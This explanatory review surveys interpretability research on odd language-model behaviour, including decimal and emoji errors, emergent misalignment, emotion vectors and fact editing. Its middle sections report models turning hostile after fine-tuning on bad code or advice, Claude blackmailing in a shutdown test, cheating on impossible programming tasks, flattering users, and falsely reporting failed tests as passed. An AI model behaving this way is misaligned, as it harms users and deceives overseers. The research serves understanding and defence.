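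In 2024 the research lab Transluce proposed a more specific cause. Its software, Monitor, shows which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are active on a prompt and groups them by the concepts they respond to. When the model compared 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor showed active neurons that respond to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both associations favor the wrong answer, that 9.11 is larger, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Suppressing these neurons raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

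A user also reached a similar explanation for a letter-counting error with Monitor, and described it in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter about the lab. When the user asked Llama how many times the letter *r* occurs in *berry*, it answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because *Rs* is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. This is a single conversation without a control, so suppressing unrelated neurons might also have changed the answer.

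Suppressing the date and verse neurons changed the model's accuracy, which is causal evidence that they affect the decimal error. It does not show what activates these neurons or why they matter more for some wordings than for others.

### Attention heads and the wording of the question

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied how prompt format affects decimal comparison in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered incorrectly when the question had the labels *Q:* and *A:*, and nearly always did so in its own chat format. It answered correctly when the plain question ended with *Answer:*. The numbers were the same each time, so the format must affect how the model processes them.

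Sandoval used activation patching to find out where this happens. Copying the full output of a late layer from the plain prompt into the *Q:* prompt produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 produced the right answer, while copying that of layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the opposite direction made the model give the wrong answer to the plain prompt. These results suggest that attention in layer 10 carries something that determines the answer.

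Sandoval also tested whether the share of attention output from format tokens causes the error. In layer 10, this share was 75.6 percent in failing prompts and 59.4 percent in working ones. The error remained when Sandoval set the share to values between 40 and 60 percent, so the difference seems to be a side effect rather than the cause.

Sandoval's main claim, which is much more surprising, is that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough to correct the answer, while 7 never are and odd-numbered heads never help. The claim needs strong evidence, because there is no obvious reason why training would divide the work between even and odd heads. Heads 0 and 1 could swap numbers, along with their weights, without changing the model's output.

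The evidence in Sandoval's paper is inconsistent. One table gives a success rate of zero for patching a single head, but a chart shows every even-numbered head succeeding alone. Sandoval writes in the introduction that all 32 heads are necessary, but reports in the results that eight are enough. The main results are based on 1,000 trials, with the model set to always choose its most likely next token. With that setting, the same prompt should give the same answer every time, so the 1,000 trials provide little more evidence than one. For other models, the paper gives error rates such as 25 and 95 percent from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10 percent.

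The patching has another weakness. The two prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval copied activations between the positions they had in common. The failing prompt starts with *Q:*, so its words come slightly later than the same words in the plain prompt, and a copied activation could replace that of a different word. The prompts are not the minimal pair that patching requires, and changing several positions at once could change the answer for reasons unrelated to comparing numbers.

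The logit-lens evidence is also limited because it concerns the token *9*, which begins both the right answer and the wrong one, 9.11. At layer 25, the model gave this token a much higher probability in the plain format than in the *Q:* format, which Sandoval takes as commitment to the correct answer.

Finally, the result may apply only to this pair of numbers. The model made the error in the *Q:* format on only two of the five pairs Sandoval tried. The patch corrected 9.8 and 9.11 but not 10.9 and 10.11. The text nevertheless describes the intervention as succeeding on 80 percent of the pairs. The experiments give some reason to think the format affects the answer through attention in layer 10, but little reason to believe in a division between even and odd heads.

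### Do the two explanations compete?

The two explanations could describe different steps of one mechanism. The format might change what the heads in layer 10 bring to later positions, which might make neurons for dates and verses more active. The errors would then depend on both the heads and the neurons. Alternatively, the format might affect the answer without involving these neurons, and the neurons might separately make the wrong answer more likely.

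Sandoval tried to correct the error using eight neurons that were more active in the failing chat format than in a working one. Adding the difference back never corrected the answer, but most of these neurons had nearly the same activity in both formats, so there was little difference to add. Transluce had instead chosen neurons by the concepts they respond to. A neuron for Bible verses might be equally active in both formats and still contribute to the error, so Sandoval's failed attempt is not strong evidence against Transluce's account.

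Five number pairs are too few to settle what causes the error, but they give some evidence that resembling a date or a verse is not enough. The model compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both formats, although these pairs also resemble dates or verses. The association with September 11 may be unusually strong, but that would not explain the error on 10.9 and 10.11.

A better test would use mediation analysis, the method Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias. It would need many number pairs and prompts in which every word occupies the same position. Researchers would first patch the layer 10 heads and measure how much accuracy improves. They would then patch the heads again while holding the date and verse neurons at their values from the failing prompt.

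Suppose that patching the heads raises accuracy from 20 to 90 percent, but only to 30 percent when the neurons are held fixed. Most of the heads' effect would then pass through the neurons, and the two explanations would describe the same mechanism. If accuracy still rose to 90 percent, the heads would work by another route. As controls, the experiment would also need to hold fixed equally active neurons for unrelated concepts and test number pairs that don't resemble dates or verses. It could then show whether the association matters in general or only for a few familiar numbers.

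### How a missing emoji produces a wrong one

The seahorse emoji became a popular test in September 2025. According to the *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that compares models on it, a post on X on September 6 drew attention to ChatGPT's confused replies. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a long answer with various emoji and remarks such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

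Futurism's *In Its Confusion* presented the replies as an example of sycophancy, in which ChatGPT invents facts to satisfy the user. But someone who asks whether an emoji exists hasn't necessarily expressed an opinion, and a fish emoji doesn't satisfy a user who wanted a seahorse. The AI researcher Theia Vogel offered a more specific explanation, based on the logit lens, in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025).

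In this account, once a model has written that the seahorse emoji exists, it starts to produce it as it would any other emoji. In the middle layers, it forms a vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The equivalent vector for a fish or a horse leads to a real emoji, but no token matches the one for a seahorse, and the model still has to choose a token. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang, in which the last matrix compares the vector with every available token and the closest match is a fish emoji.

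A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose the vector has only three entries, for the sea, horses and emoji, and its value is (1.2, 1, 1.5). To score a token, the last matrix multiplies matching entries and adds up the products:

- A fish emoji, (1, 0, 1), scores 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7.
- A horse emoji, (0, 1, 1), scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.
- The word *seahorse*, (1, 1, 0), scores 1.2 + 1 = 2.2.

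A seahorse emoji, (1, 1, 1), would score 3.7 and easily win, but the vocabulary doesn't contain one, so the fish wins even though the vector represented the seahorse correctly. In a real model, the vector has thousands of entries, and an emoji may consist of several tokens that the model chooses one at a time.

The account can also explain why the replies go on for so long. The text contains no mistake to correct until the model prints the fish. The fish then becomes part of the model's input and conflicts with the words introducing a seahorse, so an apology or correction is likely to follow. If the correction again introduces a seahorse emoji, the model forms a similar vector and prints another wrong emoji.

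This explanation of the wrong emoji is plausible, but it is based more on observation than on intervention. The logit-lens readings don't show that later layers use the combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" to choose the fish, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* warns that even plausible readings can be hard to interpret. The logit lens also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, so we can only infer from models with public weights that the explanation applies to ChatGPT.

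If this account is right, removing the "sea" part of the vector should make a horse emoji more likely, and removing the "emoji" part should lead the model to write the word *seahorse*. Researchers could also add a new token whose entry in the last matrix matches the combined vector. The model should then choose that token and, if the token also has a suitable input vector, continue without correcting itself.

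### Why models say the emoji exists

The missing token doesn't explain why a model answers yes. It usually does so before it tries to print the emoji, and choosing the nearest token doesn't require the answer to be yes. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two guesses from Vogel. The models may have learned the claim that the emoji exists from the many people who believe it, or inferred it because so many other sea animals have an emoji. Both guesses could be true, and neither comes from the logit lens.

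People make the same mistake, which Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* describes as a shared false memory. The Unicode standard, which determines which emoji are official, has never included a seahorse, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, did find a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a Japanese word processor from 1988. People are probably not remembering that one, since they often describe a particular modern design with a curled tail, usually facing left.

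Comparing the seahorse with other missing emoji could help separate Vogel's two guesses. If models also claim that there are emoji for other sea animals that have none, and people don't misremember those emoji, inference from similar emoji becomes the better explanation. If models make the claim only about the seahorse, they more likely learned it from people.

Results for other invented things suggest that models don't usually answer yes when asked directly whether such a thing exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six main models on terms and names that don't exist. The models wrongly accepted them as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4 percent of the time when asked what they meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent in Gemma 3. A seahorse emoji is more plausible than most invented terms, since seahorses and emoji are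 both familiar. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could switch off the default refusal even when the model lacked the requested fact. Familiarity may have a similar effect with the seahorse emoji, but the published account does not test this.

Models have since become better at answering whether a seahorse emoji exists. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly while ChatGPT still failed, and that both had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, all five models, including GPT-5.4, answered that there is no such emoji, and one, Sonar Pro, cited Emojipedia. Published discussions of the error have evidently reached some models through their training data or web searches, so a correct answer today is little evidence of why earlier models got it wrong. It also doesn't show that the process for choosing an emoji has changed, because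 a model that answers no doesn't have to print one.

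## Changes of character: emergent misalignment and emotional reactions

Some odd behaviors look more like a change of character than a mistake in one kind of answer, such as printing the wrong emoji. A polite assistant may turn hostile after a little training on bad code, or it may express frustration at a task it keeps failing and then cheat. Researchers have linked both behaviors to directions in the model's activations that also respond to characters in ordinary fiction.

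### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* reports that about 20 percent of its answers to non-coding questions were troubling. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because the training examples contained no hostile opinions.

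The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the control experiments. A model trained on the same requests but with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. "Jailbroken" models, which accept harmful requests, behaved differently from the model trained on insecure code.

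The educational control is the most informative. Its answers contained the same flawed code, so learning to write such code can't be enough to make a model hostile. The hostility must come from what giving someone flawed code they didn't ask for implies about the assistant.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first checked whether the effect was specific to code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced misalignment, and they did so in all eight areas. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

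The team also produced misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, they took this as a hint that training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

To find out what that was, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each of 2.1 million features,

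change = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent.

The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and also responded to jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The subtraction result is stronger evidence because the team had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment.

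The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while adding a satire feature led to factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how these features interact.

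The toxic persona feature could also reveal a problem before it appeared in the model's answers. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad.

Reversing the change took very little training. The team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 percent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. But after longer retraining, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Training on another subject seems to have suppressed the hostility without fully undoing the effects of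 the original fine-tuning.

### From a spreading skill to a change of persona

Wang and colleagues propose that the model's persona shifts, although the behavior looked like a bad skill that had spread from code to other subjects. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, including a malicious character. A character who gives dangerous car advice is also likely to recommend robbing a bank, so the model changes on subjects that the fine-tuning never covered.

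This explains the result of the educational control, because a well-meaning teacher could also write insecure code on request. It also fits the written reasoning of the misaligned o3-mini models, where the terms "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the steering results, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

If different bad datasets strengthen the same persona, the resulting models should have something in common internally. Soligo and colleagues reported such a similarity in 2025, after computing a difference-in-means direction for misalignment in models trained on different datasets. Most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, and subtracting a direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others.

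*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The researchers copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original toward the misalignment direction. The same three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

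They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored an average of 59 to 119 percent of the heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. These results are good evidence of a shared mechanism in this small model, though they come from nine test prompts. All three datasets also consist of bad advice, so the results can't show whether training on insecure code uses the same heads.

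### Rival explanations

The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers the simpler explanation that fine-tuning damaged the controls added by assistant training, so the model went back to imitating all kinds of text. Two of OpenAI's results count against this. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have the same effect, so the damage would have to be specific to bad examples. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training also scored 7 percent for misalignment because of problems in a few narrow areas, but became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice. That version had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning could still have damaged controls that came from that training.

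Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. They measured this resemblance in the model before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity (prompt's activation, average activation of the training prompts)

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from the training data produced less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, and both choices can make a relationship look stronger. For the three advice datasets, the correlation may also partly reflect how open-ended the prompts were, since open-ended prompts leave more room for an evil answer and tended to be closer to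 the training data. This did not explain the result for insecure code.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. So the change is less uniform than the phrase "evil persona" suggests.

The format of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also found that the shared direction does not extend to every dataset. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered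 its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent.

This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction for all datasets, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because differences in subject and style between code and medical advice also affect the directions. Wang and colleagues had already found that their insecure-code model differed most from the others, both in its behavior and in which persona features were active.

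Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil. In the prompted models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged close to zero (−0.08), but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3. The fine-tuned Olmo had nearly the same correlation as the prompted one (−0.65), so the test doesn't clearly separate a persona from the effect of fine-tuning.

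The two accounts can be combined. Fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The persona would then explain what kind of answers the model gives, and a prompt's distance from the training data would help predict when it gives them. Neither account easily explains why training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause misalignment. In Qwen2.5, the direction produced by this training had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction produced by training on bad medical advice.

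### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment may have been relatively easy to trace because researchers created it with narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 models that researchers had built to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts, some were trained to hide a secret word, and six were models with emergent misalignment. The experimenters ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original version. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

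δ = mean of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original)

This average difference often revealed the subject of the training. They read it with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records the token the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included *stocks*, *investments* and *high*. When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

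They also gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns risky investments, the model can improve on all of them by shifting its activations toward that subject on every input. Training doesn't penalize this shift on unrelated text, such as text about gardening. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as overfitting would predict. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended peculiarity less well.

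Ordinary assistant training covers many subjects and kinds of request, so no single shift would help with all of them. A researcher comparing a chat model with its base model therefore can't expect an equally obvious difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge similar advantages in their own study, where they already knew which behavior to look for, could score it easily, and compared models before and after a brief, narrow round of training. Their success doesn't show that the same method would find an unknown problem in an ordinary model.

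### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotional reactions are a harder case in this respect, because they appear in ordinary chat models that nobody trained for the purpose. Models apologize, express enthusiasm and sound frustrated when they are stuck. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of these reactions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as *calm* and *desperate*. For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. They then computed

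emotion vector = mean activation on stories with this emotion − mean activation across all the emotions

They averaged the activations over each story from its 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of properties unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

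To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the team added or subtracted them while Claude worked. In one scenario, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 here, because the final version recognized the test too often to attempt blackmail at all.

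Other tests measured reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test of success without doing the task. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible by honest means. The test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so Claude could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. At a strength of 5 percent of the residual stream vector's typical length, steering had these effects:

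| Intervention | Blackmail | Cheating on the sum task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70 percent with it strongly added. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Strongly adding anger also reduced blackmail, because Claude told the whole company about the affair instead.

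Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting it made Claude harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift.

The emotional influence was not always visible in the text. Claude cheated more often with "desperate" added, but its reasoning on the sum task contained no clear signs of desperation. With "calm" subtracted, however, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

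### Desperation or a failing task

Steering with the "desperate" vector changes Claude's behavior, but the vector may represent something other than an emotion. Stories about desperate people also tend to describe urgent problems and failed attempts. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the failure. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or any mention of cheating. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction for "task badness".

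In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, activity along the task-badness direction rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the residual stream vector's length over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 points. Subtracting the direction at a strength of 25 percent lowered cheating on one task from 97 to 39 percent, a larger reduction than subtracting a desperation direction produced. However, splitting the task-badness direction into parts revealed that the part related to mood had the largest effect, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for emotion.

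At a higher strength of 50 percent, Qwen never cheated, but for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had failed. Anyone who measured only cheating would have counted this as a complete success. The pattern was also different in GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in cheating.

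Other studies have checked whether emotion directions do more than random ones. In vision-language models, which process images as well as text, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that adding an emotion vector selectively made the matching emotion label more likely, while random vectors of the same length did not. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in two small Qwen models that classified tweets as positive or negative. Removing eight emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than equally large random changes did. On movie reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. They conclude that this doesn't establish a specifically emotional mechanism, since the directions may carry general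 information about sentiment.

### What the vectors show about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They say that this does not imply subjective experience, and that their study does not address whether a model could have it.

Some of their findings also make a simple comparison with human emotions difficult. The same vectors respond to the emotions of Claude, the user and fictional characters, and they mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The team looked for an emotional state that lasts through the conversation and found no convincing evidence of one, though Claude could still retrieve earlier emotions through attention.

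The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In people, they argue, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. The Claude study measured what the model wrote and chose, which they consider evidence of learned emotion concepts rather than of emotions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises the similar possibility that the "desperate" vector merely marks contexts that human writers associate with desperation.

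Goldenberg and Gross also object that the vectors in Claude are consistent, unlike the patterns of brain activity in human emotions, which vary between people and occasions. This objection is less persuasive, because averaging over 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much the individual cases vary. Their point about attention is easier to test. Ferrando and colleagues added their "unknown" feature and measured its effect on attention. Researchers could do the same with the "afraid" vector, measuring whether attention heads attend more to threatening parts of the text and whether the change lasts.

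## When the located site does not control the behavior

Subtracting the "desperate" vector stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from cheating on a programming task. Results like this encourage researchers to assume that if they know which part of a network determines a behavior, they can change the behavior by intervening there. Many studies also rely on the reverse assumption, that a successful intervention confirms the location.

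### Editing stored facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, was an influential early use of the assumption. It reported that stored facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". The team located these computations with causal tracing, the kind of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For *The Space Needle is in the city of*, they would add noise to the landmark's name and check which activations from the normal run bring back *Seattle* when patched in. Averaged over many facts, the strongest MLP effects were in fairly early layers. The team's editing method, ROME, therefore rewrites part of one MLP in those layers to make the model give a different answer.

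Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit a particular fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. Their main score was

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

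Edits did not reliably score higher where tracing found more of the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little other variation to explain. The better evidence is that tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation, even when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. It explained the most when they trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy input, which is nearly the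 situation that tracing creates.

Causal tracing mainly shows which activations carry a fact through the network. Where the model stores the fact and where an edit can overwrite it are separate questions. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit can work in a layer that normally contributes nothing to the fact. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit for *Seattle*, an edit in layer 6 that ends up adding 12 to the logit for *Paris* will still change the answer. Similarly, several directions could each make a model refuse. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage.

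Tracing can still guide choices other than which layer to edit. It pointed to the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when applied at that token than at others. The negative result about layers comes from two models with at most 6 billion parameters each.

### One wrong sign

Steering changes activations rather than weights, so location might be a better guide for steering. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested this on single-token mistakes. In long calculations, models sometimes write a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but do everything else correctly.

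Qwen2.5-72B made this mistake when computing the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers. The standard method multiplies each number in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid (D₁ to D₄ below) and combines the four products with alternating signs. Qwen wrote

−3·D₁ − (−4)·D₂ − (−4)·D₃ − (−3)·D₄ = 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The sign before the third product should be a plus. That product would then contribute −120 instead of +120, and the answer would be 83.

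The team collected such errors from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They also used integration by parts, a calculus method in which each step introduces a new minus sign. Of the 3,253 solutions, 1,528 had a sign error and 1,725 were correct. The team used 1,000 to choose layers and directions and kept the other 2,253 for the main tests. In each test, the model read its own solution up to the token before the sign. The team then measured the lead of the sign the model had written, which is that sign's logit minus the other sign's.

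According to the logit lens, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. In the determinant example, minus was ahead by 4.82 logits before any layer had run, apparently because Qwen associates the preceding token with a minus. Minus then fell behind in the middle layers and gained a lasting lead only in the last 5 percent of the network. Across all five models, only 26 of the 703 determinant errors in this analysis showed a lasting early preference for the wrong sign. The analysis left out about a third of the determinant errors, those in which the written sign ended behind or less than 2 logits ahead.

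This is a loose sense of "located" because it specifies a depth rather than a small set of parts, and a model's next token has to be determined no later than the last layer. Correct signs also appeared late in most cases, so the depth doesn't distinguish errors from right answers.

### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how much each MLP adds directly to the lead. They compared solutions in which a model wrote minus with solutions in which it wrote plus, and described three roles:

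- A stamp pushes toward minus whichever sign the model writes. On Qwen's determinant errors, layer 75 added an average of 1.74 logits toward minus when Qwen wrote minus, and still added 0.72 toward minus when it wrote plus.
- An amplifier supports whichever sign the model writes. Layer 79 of Llama 3.3 70B added 1.13 toward minus when Llama wrote minus, and 2.99 toward plus when it wrote plus.
- A rescue layer opposes a stamp. Layer 77 of Qwen pushes hardest toward plus in the cases where Qwen writes plus.

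An example with invented numbers illustrates how these roles could affect the third sign in the determinant. Suppose plus is ahead by 1 when the late layers begin. A stamp that adds 2 toward minus puts minus ahead by 1. If a rescue layer then adds 3 toward plus, plus leads by 2 and Qwen gets 83. If the rescue layer adds nothing, Qwen writes minus and gets 323. An amplifier in place of the stamp might increase the lead of plus from 1 to 3. But if minus were ahead at the start, the same amplifier would make the mistake harder to undo.

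The team found no layer that stamps a plus sign. They suggest that models learn the habit from mathematical writing, which puts a sign on negative results but usually not on positive ones. The errors fit this idea, since the models wrongly wrote a minus sign 1,037 times and a plus sign 491 times. In Qwen, the stamp in layer 78 was already present in the base model, and assistant training strengthened it.

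### Subtracting the minus direction

To steer the models, the team took the difference between the last matrix's entries for the minus and plus tokens and scaled it to length 1. They then changed the output h of two late layers in each model:

new h = h − α(h·d)d

Here d is the direction and α is the dose. If h has a component of 2 along d, a dose of 1 reduces it to 0 and a dose of 3 turns it into −4. The main tests used a dose of 3, so they reversed the layers' contribution rather than only removing it.

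In Llama, this flipped the sign in 13 of 14 held-out integration errors where the model had written a wrong minus. In Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, it flipped 3 of 68. The table combines both batches and gives the result for determinants first, then for integrals:

| Model | Errors that peak late | Wrong minus flipped | Correct minus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% / 70% | 39% / 54% | 59% / 37% |
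| Mistral Small 24B | 95% / 95% | 34% / 76% | 63% / 75% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% / 100% | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% / 97% | 35% / 81% | 95% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% / 100% | 28% / 37% | 42% / 0% |

Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. This control is easy to pass because a random direction barely changes the difference between two particular logits, while d is that difference.

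The last column of the table matters more. In Llama, the intervention flipped nearly every correct minus sign but no correct plus signs. The intervention controls which sign Llama writes, but not whether that sign is correct. Copying average activations from correct solutions into the same late layers repaired almost no errors once the team matched the solutions by sign. The late layers seem to produce correct and incorrect signs in much the same way, so the cause of the mistake, such as a failure to track the alternating signs, may lie earlier in the network.

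The replays were also imperfect. The models had always chosen their most likely token, so on replay the sign they wrote should again have been more likely than the opposite sign. This held for only 66 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors. It held for 145 of Phi's 146, so imperfect replay doesn't explain Phi's resistance.

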